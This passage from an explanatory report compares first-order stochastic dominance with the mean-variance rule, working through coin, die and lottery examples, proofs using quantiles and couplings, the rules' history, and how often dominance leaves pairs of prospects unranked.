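# First-order stochastic dominance and the mean-variance rule

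## What are the two rules, and what do they compare?

First-order stochastic dominance and the mean-variance rule both compare options with uncertain outcomes, such as investments, insurance policies or bets. Dominance ranks one option above another when, for every possible level of outcome, the first option is at least as likely to reach it. The mean-variance rule considers only the average outcome and the spread around it, favoring a higher average and a narrower spread. Economists use both rules, which can give different rankings even when the outcomes depend on a single coin toss.

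### One coin and two bets

Suppose two bets depend on the same toss of a fair coin. Bet A pays 1 on heads and 2 on tails, and bet B pays 2 on heads and 4 on tails. B pays twice as much as A however the coin lands, so nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose A.

Each bet is a *prospect*, an option whose outcome is uncertain. A prospect's *distribution* is its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The distribution does not include which side of the coin brings which payment, so a bet that pays 2 on heads and 1 on tails has the same distribution as A, although the two bets pay different amounts on every toss.

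The *mean* of a prospect is its average outcome, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For A that is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5, and for B it is 3. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the outcomes from the mean. Both of A's payments lie 0.5 away from 1.5, so its variance is 0.25. Both of B's lie 1 away from 3, so its variance is 1. (The square root of the variance, the *standard deviation*, is 0.5 for A and 1 for B.)

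The most cautious form of the mean-variance rule ranks one prospect above another if its mean is no lower and its variance no higher, with at least one of the two strictly better. B, which is the same bet at double the pay, has both a higher mean and a higher variance, so the rule does not rank the two bets.

Doubling every payment always doubles the mean but multiplies the variance by four, because variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Squaring also treats distances above and below the mean alike, so B's payment of 4 adds as much to its "risk" as its payment of 2 does.

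### Comparing whole distributions

Dominance avoids the problem by keeping the entire distribution in view. There are two handy ways of writing a distribution down. The *cumulative distribution function*, or CDF, written F(x), is the probability that the outcome is x or less. The *tail probability* at x is the probability that the outcome is at least x (the tail here is the upper end of the distribution and has nothing to do with the coin). For the two bets the values are these:

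| Level x | A: chance of x or less | B: chance of x or less | A: chance of at least x | B: chance of at least x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |

In the last two columns, B's chance is never lower than A's. Both bets are certain to pay at least 1, but B is also certain to pay at least 2, while A has only an even chance of doing so, and only B can pay 3 or 4. This is what first-order stochastic dominance requires. In *Lecture 10* of an MIT microeconomics course, Wolitzky (2015) offers it as the natural answer to when one lottery is unambiguously better than another. For every amount of money, the better lottery is more likely to yield at least that amount. Strictly, it only has to be at least as likely for every amount and more likely for at least one.

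If x is a target, the CDF value F(x) is roughly the chance of falling short of it, which *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 1999) calls "underachievement". The paper describes stochastic dominance as a comparison on a continuum of criteria, one for each target, whereas a mean-variance comparison has two. Two numbers are easier to compute and plot than a continuum, but they leave out a good deal of information. A third bet might pay 1 with probability one fifth and 3.5 with probability four fifths. Its mean is 3 and its variance is 1, the same as B's, so any rule based only on mean and variance must treat the two as equally good. Yet the third bet pays less than 2 one time in five, which B never does, and it pays at least 3 four times in five, compared with half the time for B. Stochastic dominance does not rank these two bets either, but it does not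 treat them as equal.

### Where utility comes in

Most of economics compares prospects by *expected utility*. A utility function, u, gives each outcome a number for how much the chooser values it, and the expected utility of a prospect is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, stress that this rule follows from a theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms must choose as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

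A classic choice for u is the logarithm, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century. The natural logarithms of 1, 2 and 4 are 0, 0.69 and 1.39, so the expected utility of A is about 0.35 and that of B is about 1.04.

The logarithm rises more and more slowly, so going from 2 to 4 adds only as much utility as going from 1 to 2. Such a function is called concave, and a concave utility function expresses *risk aversion*, a preference for receiving a prospect's average outcome for certain over taking the prospect. A certain payment of 1.5 has a utility of 0.41, which is more than bet A's expected utility of 0.35, so a chooser with this utility function would swap A for its mean.

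However, risk aversion is no reason to prefer A to B. Anyone who prefers more to less gets more utility from 2 than from 1, and more from 4 than from 2, so B has the higher expected utility for them whether they are risk-averse or risk-seeking. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński make the general point that a dominating prospect is better in every model where larger outcomes are preferred, regardless of attitude to risk.

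Dominance is useful in practice largely because, where it holds, an economist can predict a person's choice knowing only that their utility function is increasing. HET Website's *Riskiness*, a page from an online history of economic thought, starts from the problem that economists cannot observe anyone's utility, though they can compare distributions.

### The two forms of the mean-variance rule

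"The mean-variance rule" is a name for two different things, and the difference matters a great deal for any comparison with dominance.

Under the *mean-variance criterion*, the cautious form already applied to the coin, one option is better than another if its mean is at least as high and its variance is no higher, with at least one of these strictly better. If one option has both a higher mean and a higher variance, the criterion does not rank the two. An investor choosing from a menu of portfolios can use it to eliminate every portfolio that is worse than another on the menu. The remaining portfolios form the *efficient set*, and the criterion does not rank them against one another.

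The *mean-variance score* settles the matter by fixing a price for variance. In its simplest version the score of a prospect is

mean − λ × variance,

where λ is a positive number that stands for how much the chooser dislikes variance. Other versions use some different function that rises in the mean and falls in the variance. The score is a complete rule, because any two scores are either equal or one is larger.

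Bet A scores 1.5 − 0.25λ and bet B scores 3 − λ. If λ is 1, B scores 2 and A scores 1.25. If λ is 2, both score 1. Above 2, A scores higher than B; at λ = 3, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0. So the score ranks the two bets where the criterion does not, but the ranking is wrong for choosers whose λ is above 2. A certain payment of nothing has mean 0 and variance 0, so it also scores 0. At λ = 3, B therefore scores no higher than a certain payment of nothing, even though B never pays less than 2.

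Even a small λ can make the score favour A, because λ has units of 1/money and its effect depends on the size of the stakes. If A pays 200 or 400 and B pays 400 or 800, the means are 300 and 600, the variances are 10,000 and 40,000, and a λ of 0.02 gives A a score of 100 and B a score of −200. In general, if all four of the original payments are multiplied by k, the order flips at λ = 2/k. So for any positive λ, however small, the score favours the bet that pays half as much when the stakes are large enough.

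If the standard deviation replaces the variance, A scores 1.5 − 0.5λ and B scores 3 − λ, so their ranking flips at λ = 3 whatever the stakes. The criterion stays the same, because a higher variance always means a higher standard deviation.

The two forms are consistent. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński note that if one prospect is at least as good as another by the criterion, its score is at least as high for every positive λ. The converse also holds. If the score is at least as high for every positive λ, then letting λ shrink towards zero shows that the mean is no lower, and letting it grow without limit shows that the variance is no higher. The criterion therefore ranks a pair when all choosers with such scores agree. Choosers with λ below 2 disagree with those with λ above 2 about A and B, so the criterion does not rank the two prospects.

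The two forms therefore go wrong in different ways. The score can reverse a ranking that dominance gives. The criterion can miss one, as it does with the coin, but cannot reverse it, because a dominating prospect always has the higher mean when both means are finite. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* credits this result about means to Peter Fishburn's 1980 work. A criticism of "mean-variance" that is true of the score may be false of the criterion, and a defence of the criterion does not defend the score, so the rest of this report treats them separately.

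### Where the rules came from

The mean-variance rule grew out of a problem with an older rule, which told investors to pick the securities with the greatest discounted expected return. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, pointed out that an investor who follows the older rule puts all the money into one security, or is indifferent among several that tie, and never prefers a diversified portfolio to every undiversified one. Since sensible investors do diversify, he rejected the rule both as a description of behaviour and as advice.

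Markowitz's replacement was the "expected returns-variance of returns" rule, which explains how investors spread their money as well as the fact that they do. His example of a poor spread is sixty railway securities, because firms in one industry tend to do badly together, which keeps the variance of the whole portfolio high. He stated the rule as a criterion, with an efficient set from which the investor then picks. Later in the paper he considered an investor who maximises a utility that depends only on mean and variance, which is the score. He observed that such an investor never accepts a fair bet, meaning one with an average gain of zero, so he thought the rule more plausible for investment than for speculation.

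Johnstone and Lindley report that Markowitz later pointed to a 1940 paper in Italian by the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti as a model of decisions in terms of mean and variance that preceded his own.

The score form owes more to Tobin's *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk* (1958). Tobin wanted to know why anyone holds cash when government bonds pay interest and cash does not. His answer was that bonds can lose value, and that investors weigh the extra return against the extra risk. He drew this trade-off as indifference curves, each joining the combinations of mean and standard deviation that an investor finds equally good. Drawing these curves requires the strong assumption that the two numbers give a complete ranking. Tobin warned that the curves "do not necessarily exist" and gave special conditions under which they do.

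Dominance has a longer and more scattered history. The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* finds versions of the idea in use as early as 1932, and Ogryczak and Ruszczyński trace its origin to the theory of majorization, a branch of mathematics from the 1930s that compares how unevenly lists of numbers are spread out. In *Ordered Families of Distributions*, Lehmann (1955) compared several ways to define what it means for a random variable to tend to increase with the parameter of its distribution. He was interested in the power of statistical tests rather than in choice.

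Economists took up the ordering with Quirk and Saposnik's *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions* (1962). The name "first-order stochastic dominance" goes back to Hadar and Russell's *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (1969). Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy published *The Efficiency Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* the same year. According to HET Website, the two pairs worked independently on similar definitions, as did Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, whose papers followed in 1970 and 1971. Wong (2006) lists Hanoch and Levy, and Rothschild and Stiglitz, among those who commented on the limits of the older mean-variance criterion.

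Mean-variance analysis survived those doubts. Johnstone and Lindley call it by far the most widely recognised framework for business decisions, from building a factory to weighting the oil stocks in a pension fund. *Time-consistent portfolio selection with monotone mean-variance preferences* (2025) still calls it a "cornerstone" in mathematical finance, but acknowledges that it can favour an obviously worse strategy because variance penalises gains above the average. Dominance has also become a standard tool, and researchers are still extending it. *A new stochastic dominance criterion for dependent random variables with applications* (2026) adapts it to outcomes that depend on one another, such as the returns on two shares in the same industry, and uses the result to select assets for a portfolio.

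## What does first-order stochastic dominance require?

Bets A and B depend on the same coin, but most prospects, such as two shares or two job offers, are not decided by the same event. First-order stochastic dominance can still rank some of them because it compares only their distributions.

### The definition

In symbols, prospect X dominates prospect Y if

P(X ≥ x) ≥ P(Y ≥ x) for every x.

The same condition in terms of CDFs has the inequality the other way round:

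F_X(x) ≤ F_Y(x) for every x.

The better prospect has the lower CDF. *Betting on Bets* (2026), which develops statistical tests for dominance, starts from the CDF version.

The two versions are not quite the same at a single x, because one minus F(x) is the chance of getting more than x, whereas the tail probability is the chance of getting x or more. Shaked and Shanthikumar (2007) show in *Stochastic Orders* that the two are equivalent when the condition covers every x. The chance of at least 10 is the limit of the chances of more than 9.9, more than 9.99 and so on, so if X has the higher chance of "more than" at every level, it also has the higher chance of "at least". A similar argument works in reverse.

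This is *weak* dominance, which allows ties. Every prospect weakly dominates itself, and two prospects that weakly dominate each other have the same distribution and are called stochastically equivalent. X *strictly* dominates Y if it weakly dominates Y and its tail probability is higher for at least one x. Weak dominance is therefore strict unless the two distributions are identical.

### A worked check

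Suppose X pays 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and Y pays the same amounts with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Level x | X: chance of exactly x | Y: chance of exactly x | X: chance of at least x | Y: chance of at least x | X: chance of x or less | Y: chance of x or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
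| 20 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

The tail probability at 10 is the chance of 10 plus the chance of 20, which is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for X and 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 for Y. At 20 the tail probabilities are 0.5 for X and 0.3 for Y, and at 0 both are 1. X's tail probability is higher at two levels and lower at none, so X strictly dominates Y.

The levels in between don't have to be checked separately. Neither prospect pays anything between 10 and 20, so each prospect's chance of paying at least 15 is the same as its chance of paying at least 20.

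X is less likely than Y to pay exactly 10, but only because it is less likely to pay 0 and more likely to pay 20, so comparing the chances of each exact outcome does not show whether X dominates Y.

The mean of X is 13 and the mean of Y is 10. The difference in means equals the area between the two CDFs, counted as positive where Y's CDF is higher. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019) use this fact in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*. Here Y's CDF is higher by 0.1 from 0 to 10 and by 0.2 from 10 to 20, so the area is 1 + 2 = 3. A strictly dominating prospect always has the higher mean when both means are finite, because no part of the area is negative and some of it is positive.

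A higher mean does not establish dominance, because a large positive area can outweigh a negative one. Comparing the variance, the average cube and the average fourth power as well is still not enough. Shaked and Shanthikumar report a result by Brockett and Kahane that no finite set of inequalities between such averages guarantees dominance.

### Other ways to say the same thing

Several conditions that look quite different from the definition turn out to be equivalent to it.

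Y can be turned into X by moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones. Moving a probability of 0.1 from the outcome 0 to the outcome 10 changes Y's probabilities to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Moving 0.2 from 10 to 20 then changes them to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which is X. Tarp and Østerdal (2007), in *Multivariate Discrete First Order Stochastic Dominance*, describe the same process in reverse, moving probability from better outcomes to worse ones until X becomes Y.

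The amount of probability to move up from each outcome is Y's CDF minus X's at that outcome, which is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 at 0 and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 at 10. For any two prospects with finitely many outcomes, moving this amount up to the next outcome, starting from the lowest, gives every outcome exactly the probability it has under X. If the difference were negative at any outcome, probability would have to move down there. Conversely, upward moves can raise tail probabilities but never lower them, so any prospect they produce from Y must dominate Y.

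The quantile of a prospect at p, written Q(p), is the smallest outcome x for which F(x) is at least p. The quantile at 0.5 is a median. For X, the quantile at 0.6 is 20, because the chance of 10 or less is only 0.5. For Y, it is 10, because the chance of 10 or less is 0.7. X dominates Y exactly when each of X's quantiles is at least as high as Y's. On a graph, the dominant prospect's CDF lies below the other CDF at each outcome and to the right of it at each height.

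**Common states.** Put ten numbered tickets in a hat, draw one, and let it settle both prospects at once:

| Ticket | X pays | Y pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4–5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6–7 | 20 | 10 |
| 8–10 | 20 | 20 |

X pays 0 on two tickets, 10 on three and 20 on five, so it keeps its original distribution, as does Y. X never pays less than Y on any ticket. It pays more on ticket 3, which matches the move of 0.1 probability from 0 to 10, and on tickets 6 and 7, which match the move of 0.2 probability from 10 to 20. X dominates Y exactly when such an arrangement exists.

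The original prospects need not involve tickets or be related to each other. Probability theorists call the arrangement a *coupling*. Colonius (2015), in *An invitation to coupling and copulas*, explains its use with reaction times in psychology. A subject cannot search a display with five items and a display with six items in the same trial, so the two reaction times do not come in pairs. But if one distribution dominates the other, a psychologist can construct pairs in which the time from the dominating distribution is never shorter than the other. Colonius adds that the choice of coupling is somewhat arbitrary, and it does not show how the original quantities are related.

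The equivalence between dominance and common states is a simple case of a 1965 theorem by Volker Strassen. Hansen, Holt and Peled (1978), in *A Note on First Degree Stochastic Dominance*, brought it to economists under the name "pointwise dominance". Philosophers use the equivalence in one of their arguments that a rational chooser must obey dominance.

The conditions about moves and common states also apply to outcomes that do not lie on a single number line, such as combinations of income and health. *The mass transfer approach to multivariate discrete first order stochastic dominance* (Østerdal, 2010) shows this for moves, and *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (2026) sets it out for common states.

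X dominates Y if and only if every expected-utility maximiser with an increasing utility function finds X at least as good as Y. An increasing function here may have flat stretches, where more money adds no utility. This equivalence matters most to economists. Tarp and Østerdal credit it to Lehmann and to Quirk and Saposnik.

### Why everyone prefers X only if X dominates

Suppose X does not dominate Y. Then at some level t, X's CDF is higher than Y's, so X is less likely than Y to pay more than t. We need to find one chooser with an increasing utility function who prefers Y.

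MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stochastic Dominance* uses a step utility function, where u(x) is 1 if x is more than t and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a prospect is then its chance of paying more than t, which is 1 − F_X(t) for X and 1 − F_Y(t) for Y. The chance is larger for Y, so someone with this utility function prefers Y. Wolitzky describes such a person as a consumer who only cares about getting a certain amount of money, perhaps to cover the rent.

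The proof also works for a chooser who cares at least a little about extra money above and below the rent, as arguably everyone does. We can add to the step a small multiple of a bounded function that rises everywhere. The new utility function is strictly increasing, and if the multiple is small enough, the chooser still prefers Y.

### Why everyone prefers X if X dominates

For the other direction, suppose F_X(x) ≤ F_Y(x) at every x. The proof replaces the tickets with a random number and uses quantiles to construct common states.

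1. Draw a number p between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Pay Q_X(p) to someone who holds X and Q_Y(p) to someone who holds Y.
2. These payments have the right distributions. Colonius gives the key fact, which is that Q(p) is at most x exactly when p is at most F(x). The chance that p is at most F(x) is F(x) itself, so the chance of a payment of x or less is F(x), as it should be.
3. X never pays less than Y. Q_X(p) is the smallest x at which F_X(x) reaches p. Wherever F_X has reached p, F_Y has reached it too, because F_Y is at least as high. So F_Y reaches p at the same outcome or earlier, and Q_Y(p) ≤ Q_X(p).
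4. An increasing utility function therefore gives X at least as much utility as Y for every p. Averaging over p gives X at least as high an expected utility, provided both expected utilities exist.

Steps 2 and 3 also prove that dominance implies the quantile and common-states conditions. Conversely, the common-states condition implies dominance. If X never pays less than Y in some set of common states, then X reaches x in every state where Y does, so X's tail probability at x is at least as high as Y's.

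The MIT notes prove this direction slightly differently, by drawing an outcome x from the worse prospect and replacing it with the outcome that has the same CDF value under the better one, which is never lower. This works when both CDFs are continuous and strictly increasing, but it cannot turn Y into X in the ticket example. Y pays 0 on three tickets, and only one of those zeros should become 10. The payment alone cannot determine which zero to raise, but the number p (or the ticket) can. In Wolitzky's version, paying someone according to the better prospect is like paying them according to the worse one and then sometimes adding more money.

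For X and Y it is also possible to see directly how much each chooser gains. Going from 0 to 10 adds u(10) − u(0) to a chooser's utility, and X is 0.1 more likely than Y to reach 10. Going from 10 to 20 adds u(20) − u(10), and X is 0.2 more likely to reach 20. So X's advantage in expected utility is

0.1 × [u(10) − u(0)] + 0.2 × [u(20) − u(10)].

Neither bracket can be negative if u is increasing. The advantage is about 0.58 when the utility function is the square root, which is risk-averse, and 70 when it is the square, which is risk-seeking. These numbers are on different scales, so only their signs are comparable. Shaked and Shanthikumar prove the general result in a similar way, by building an increasing function from many small steps.

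Weak dominance guarantees only a weak preference. A person who needs 30 to pay a debt and values nothing else is indifferent between X and Y, since neither can pay 30. Pomatto and colleagues state that under strict dominance, every chooser with a strictly increasing utility function strictly prefers the dominating prospect. This follows from the quantile construction. If F_X(x) is below F_Y(x) at some x, then for every p between those two values, X pays more than x while Y pays x or less. There is a positive probability of drawing such a p, and X is never worse for any other p.

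### The better prospect can still turn out worse

X statewise dominates Y if X is at least as good as Y in every state on which the prospects actually depend. Bet B statewise dominates bet A. Statewise dominance implies stochastic dominance, because X then reaches any given level whenever Y does, but stochastic dominance does not imply statewise dominance.

Suppose X and Y are drawn independently. Y pays more than X if X pays 0 and Y pays something, which has probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, or if X pays 10 and Y pays 20, which has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. So X, the dominating prospect, pays less than Y 23% of the time. It pays more 44% of the time, and the two tie the remaining 33% of the time.

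The dominating prospect can pay less than the other most of the time. Suppose bet D pays the number rolled on a fair die, while bet C pays 7 on a roll of 1 and otherwise one less than the number rolled. C's six equally likely payments are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, and D's are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so C strictly dominates D. Yet C pays less than D on five of the six rolls. *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (2016) notes that the dominating prospect is not in general more likely to pay more than the other, although it is when the two are independent.

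C pays slightly less than D on five rolls but makes up for it by paying 6 more when the die shows 1. Someone who cares only about the final payment has no reason to mind which roll brings it, but someone who expects to regret missing out on the other bet might. For such cases, *A new stochastic dominance criterion for dependent random variables with applications* proposes comparing the differences between the two payments, so that C ranks above D if the distribution of C − D dominates that of D − C. This condition fails because C − D is positive on only one roll and D − C on five. The reverse ranking also fails, since only C − D can be as large as 6. The criterion therefore leaves C and D unranked, whereas ordinary dominance favours C.

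*Dynamic Programming* offers a gentler case, with coin flips.

A payment of one dollar per head over eighteen coin flips dominates the same payment over ten flips, even though the ten flips might bring more heads if they use a separate coin. If the ten flips are the first ten of the eighteen, they cannot bring more heads. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) uses shared flips of this kind to show that one count is never below the other.

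### Changing the scale

If X dominates Y and g is a nondecreasing function, then g(X) dominates g(Y). On the tickets, X never pays less than Y, so g of X's payment is never less than g of Y's. For example, if earning more never leaves a person with less after tax, dominance before tax implies dominance after it. Strict dominance stays strict if g is strictly increasing, but it can become a tie if g is flat over some range, as when creditors take everything that either prospect pays. A decreasing function reverses the ranking, so if the amounts are losses instead of gains, Y is the better prospect.

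Dominance therefore requires only an ordering of the outcomes. If the amounts 0, 10 and 20 instead stood for a poor, a fair and a good recovery from surgery, X would still dominate Y, and we wouldn't need to decide how much better a good recovery is than a fair one. Martin Range and Østerdal (2019), in *First-order Dominance*, call it an "ordinal concept" for a related reason. Lehmann and Rojo (1992), in *Invariant Directional Orderings*, study a class of orderings, including stochastic dominance, that increasing transformations leave unchanged.

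Ranking prospects by their means can give a different order after an increasing rescaling of the outcomes. An even chance of 0 or 21 has a mean of 10.5, which is higher than a certain 10. After taking square roots, the gamble has a mean of about 2.29 and the certain payment becomes about 3.16, so the order reverses. This can happen only because neither prospect dominates the other. If one did, no increasing rescaling could put its mean below the other's.

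### Adding independent noise

People who choose between X and Y usually face other risks too, such as a change in the value of their house. Suppose Z is the amount they gain or lose from these other risks, and Z is independent of X and Y. Pomatto and colleagues give a short proof that if X dominates Y, then X + Z dominates Y + Z.

If Z turns out to be 5, both prospects shift up by 5. This is an increasing rescaling, so X + 5 dominates Y + 5, and the same holds for every other value of Z. The tail probability of X + Z is an average of these shifted tail probabilities, weighted by the probability of each value of Z. The tail probability of Y + Z is an average with the same weights, so it cannot be higher.

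For example, let Z be a fair coin toss that adds or subtracts 10:

| Level x | X + Z: chance of at least x | Y + Z: chance of at least x |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

X is still ahead or level everywhere. Half of each original lead (0.1 at 10 and 0.2 at 20) has moved up by 10, and the other half has moved down by 10.

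Shaked and Shanthikumar give a more general result for sums. If X₁ dominates Y₁ and X₂ dominates Y₂, and the two prospects in each sum are independent of each other, then X₁ + X₂ dominates Y₁ + Y₂. So the total from a hundred independent rounds of X dominates the total from a hundred independent rounds of Y.

Independence is essential. Suppose someone has promised to pay a neighbour whatever bet C pays, and must choose between holding C and holding D. With C, the payments cancel and they always end up with 0. With D, they gain 1 on five rolls out of six and lose 6 on the other. C dominates D when each stands alone, but neither dominates once the debt is included, because C avoids any loss while only D can bring a gain.

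## Why does dominance leave many pairs unranked?

Prospect X dominates Y because X's tail probability is at least as high as Y's at every level. If the order were reversed at just one level, neither prospect would dominate the other, and the two would be unranked. Pairs of prospects with many possible outcomes usually have such a level.

### A partial order

Dominance is *reflexive*, meaning every prospect weakly dominates itself. It is also *transitive*. If X weakly dominates Y and Y weakly dominates Z, then at every level X's tail probability is at least Y's, and Y's is at least Z's, so X weakly dominates Z. On distributions, dominance is also *antisymmetric*, meaning two distributions that weakly dominate each other are the same, although the prospects may be different bets. A relation with these three properties is a *partial order*. *Dynamic Programming* includes a lemma stating that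 dominance is a partial order on distributions over a finite set of outcomes.

Dominance lacks *completeness*, the property of ranking every pair or declaring a tie. Ranking by the mean is complete, as long as the means are finite. *Betting on Bets* contrasts the two orders and points out that dominance cannot compare two distributions whose CDFs cross.

### A certain 5 against X

As before, X pays 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Let S be a certain payment of 5.

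| Level x | S: chance of x or less | X: chance of x or less | S: chance of at least x | X: chance of at least x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Neither X nor S dominates the other, because X's CDF is higher from 0 up to 5 and S's is higher from 5 up to 20. S is more likely to pay at least 5, but X is more likely to pay at least 10.

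Suppose one person needs 5 for a train ticket, another needs 10, and each has a utility of 1 if the payment covers the ticket and 0 otherwise. X has an expected utility of 0.8 for both people, while S has 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so the first prefers S and the second prefers X. Adding a thousandth of the payment to each utility function makes it strictly increasing and doesn't change either preference.

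For any utility function u, the utility of S minus the expected utility of X is

0.2 × [u(5) − u(0)] − 0.8 × [u(10) − u(5)] − 0.5 × [u(20) − u(10)].

"More is better" makes all three brackets positive but leaves their relative sizes open, and the sign of the total depends on those sizes.

Assuming risk aversion as well would not rank this pair. Someone whose utility is the square root of money is risk-averse and prefers X, which has an expected utility of about 3.19, compared with 2.24 for S. But someone who gains 1 unit of utility for each unit of money up to 5, and 0.01 for each unit after that, is also risk-averse and prefers S, by 5 to 4.09.

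Two unranked options are not necessarily equally good. Y pays the same amounts as X, but with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it is also unranked against S. If S were exactly as good as both X and Y, then X and Y would be equally good, but X strictly dominates Y.

### One inequality for each threshold

Suppose all the prospects share a list of n possible outcomes, ordered from worst to best. One prospect dominates another if, for each outcome, it is at least as likely to yield that outcome or a better one. Every prospect is certain to yield at least the worst outcome, so only the other n − 1 outcomes matter. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) writes dominance as n − 1 inequalities of this kind, but in a more demanding version where every inequality must be strict.

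With two outcomes, dominance ranks every pair of prospects by the chance of the better outcome, because there is only one inequality to check. With more outcomes, there are more inequalities, and a large lead at one threshold cannot make up for a tiny deficit at another. For example, a prospect that pays a million with probability 0.999999 and nothing otherwise does not dominate a certain payment of 1. Almost everyone would take the gamble, but dominance requires every chooser who prefers more to less to agree, including one who cares almost entirely about getting at least 1.

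A less extreme case comes from a lottery-choice experiment in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024). One lottery pays 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Another pays 0, 9 or 24 with probabilities 0.625, 0.2 and 0.175. The first has twice the mean (12 against 6) and a much smaller chance of paying nothing, but only the second can pay more than 20. The paper describes the first as "nearly" dominating the second.

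### Three outcomes in a triangle

With three outcomes, two probabilities are enough to describe a prospect, so every prospect is a point on a two-dimensional diagram. EconPort's *Indifference curves and the "Fanning-Out" hypothesis*, a page from an online economics handbook, puts the probability of the worst outcome, p₁, on the horizontal axis and the probability of the best outcome, p₃, on the vertical axis. The probability of the middle outcome, p₂, is 1 − p₁ − p₃. Since p₁ and p₃ cannot add up to more than 1, the prospects fill a triangle.

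The two inequalities now mean that the dominating prospect has no higher p₁ and no lower p₃. The prospects that dominate a given point therefore lie above it, to its left, or both, and those it dominates lie below it, to its right, or both. A point that is both higher and further right has a larger chance of both the best and the worst outcome, so dominance does not rank it against the original.

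Fried (2019), in *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable*, compares a prospect with probabilities ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓ to one with ½, 0 and ½. The second lies above and to the right of the first, on a line with slope 1. An expected-utility maximiser's indifference curves in the triangle are parallel straight lines. Their slope is the utility gain from the worst outcome to the middle one, divided by the gain from the middle one to the best. Maximisers whose lines have a slope greater than 1 prefer the first prospect, and those with flatter lines prefer the second. An increasing utility function can produce any positive slope, so neither prospect dominates the other.

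The share of the triangle that dominance can rank against a given prospect depends on where the prospect lies. Fried's general formula implies that the share that dominates the prospect is p₁² + 2p₁p₂. By symmetry, the share that the prospect dominates is p₃² + 2p₃p₂. The remaining share, p₂² + 2p₁p₃, is unranked. For the prospect with three equal probabilities, each of these shares is one third. When the middle outcome is certain, the unranked share is 1, because every prospect that gives all three outcomes some chance lies above and to the right of that point.

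### Quick ways to rule dominance out

Checking every threshold is often unnecessary. X cannot dominate Y if any of the following is true:

- **X has a lower mean**, provided both means are finite.
- **X has a lower minimum.** Y is then certain to reach its own minimum and X is not.
- **X has a lower median.** The same test works for any other quantile, and for the maximum.

A pair is unranked if one test rules out dominance in one direction and a second test rules it out in the other. S cannot dominate X because its mean is lower (5 against 13), and X cannot dominate S because its minimum is lower (0 against 5).

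Dominance also cannot rank two different distributions with equal means, because the dominant one would have a higher mean. The experiment in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* includes a lottery that pays 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35. It has the same minimum, median and maximum as the lottery with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so comparing those values does not rule out dominance. But both lotteries have a mean of 12, so neither can dominate the other.

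If outcomes are never negative, squaring, cubing and raising to higher powers are all increasing functions. *Decisions with Uncertain Consequences* (2022) notes that dominance therefore puts the averages of all these powers in the same order. This provides further tests for dominance, though a violation may appear only at a high power. In the "nearly" dominant case, the lottery with the mean of 12 also has the higher average square (180 against 117) and the higher average cube (3,000 against 2,565), but the other lottery has the higher average fourth power (about 59,400 against 54,000). Comparing the maximums, 20 and 24, also rules out dominance by the first lottery and takes less calculation.

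If two normal distributions (bell curves) have different standard deviations, neither dominates the other, because the wider one has lower quantiles far enough into the lower tail and higher quantiles far enough into the upper tail. *Some Indices to Measure Departures from Stochastic Order* (del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán, 2018) compares a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 to another with mean 116 and standard deviation 20. Their quantiles z standard deviations from the mean are 100 + 10z and 116 + 20z. The second is lower when z is below −1.6, which covers about the lowest 5% of each distribution, so the second distribution does not dominate despite its much higher mean.

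### How often does dominance rank a pair?

The answer depends on where the prospects come from, but one simple model has an exact solution. Let each of two prospects, V and W, have n equally likely outcomes, and draw all 2n outcomes independently from one continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero. The chance that one prospect dominates the other is

2/(n + 1).

This is 1/3 for n = 5 and about 2% for n = 100, whichever continuous distribution the outcomes come from.

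Suppose we sort all 2n outcomes from highest to lowest and label each one V or W, according to the prospect it belongs to. Dominance depends only on the order of the labels, and every order of n Vs and n Ws is equally likely. At any point in the list, the number of Vs so far, divided by n, is the probability that V yields at least that amount. So V dominates W exactly when, counting from the top, the number of Vs never falls below the number of Ws.

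For n = 2 there are six orders:

VVWW, VWVW, VWWV, WVVW, WVWV, WWVV.

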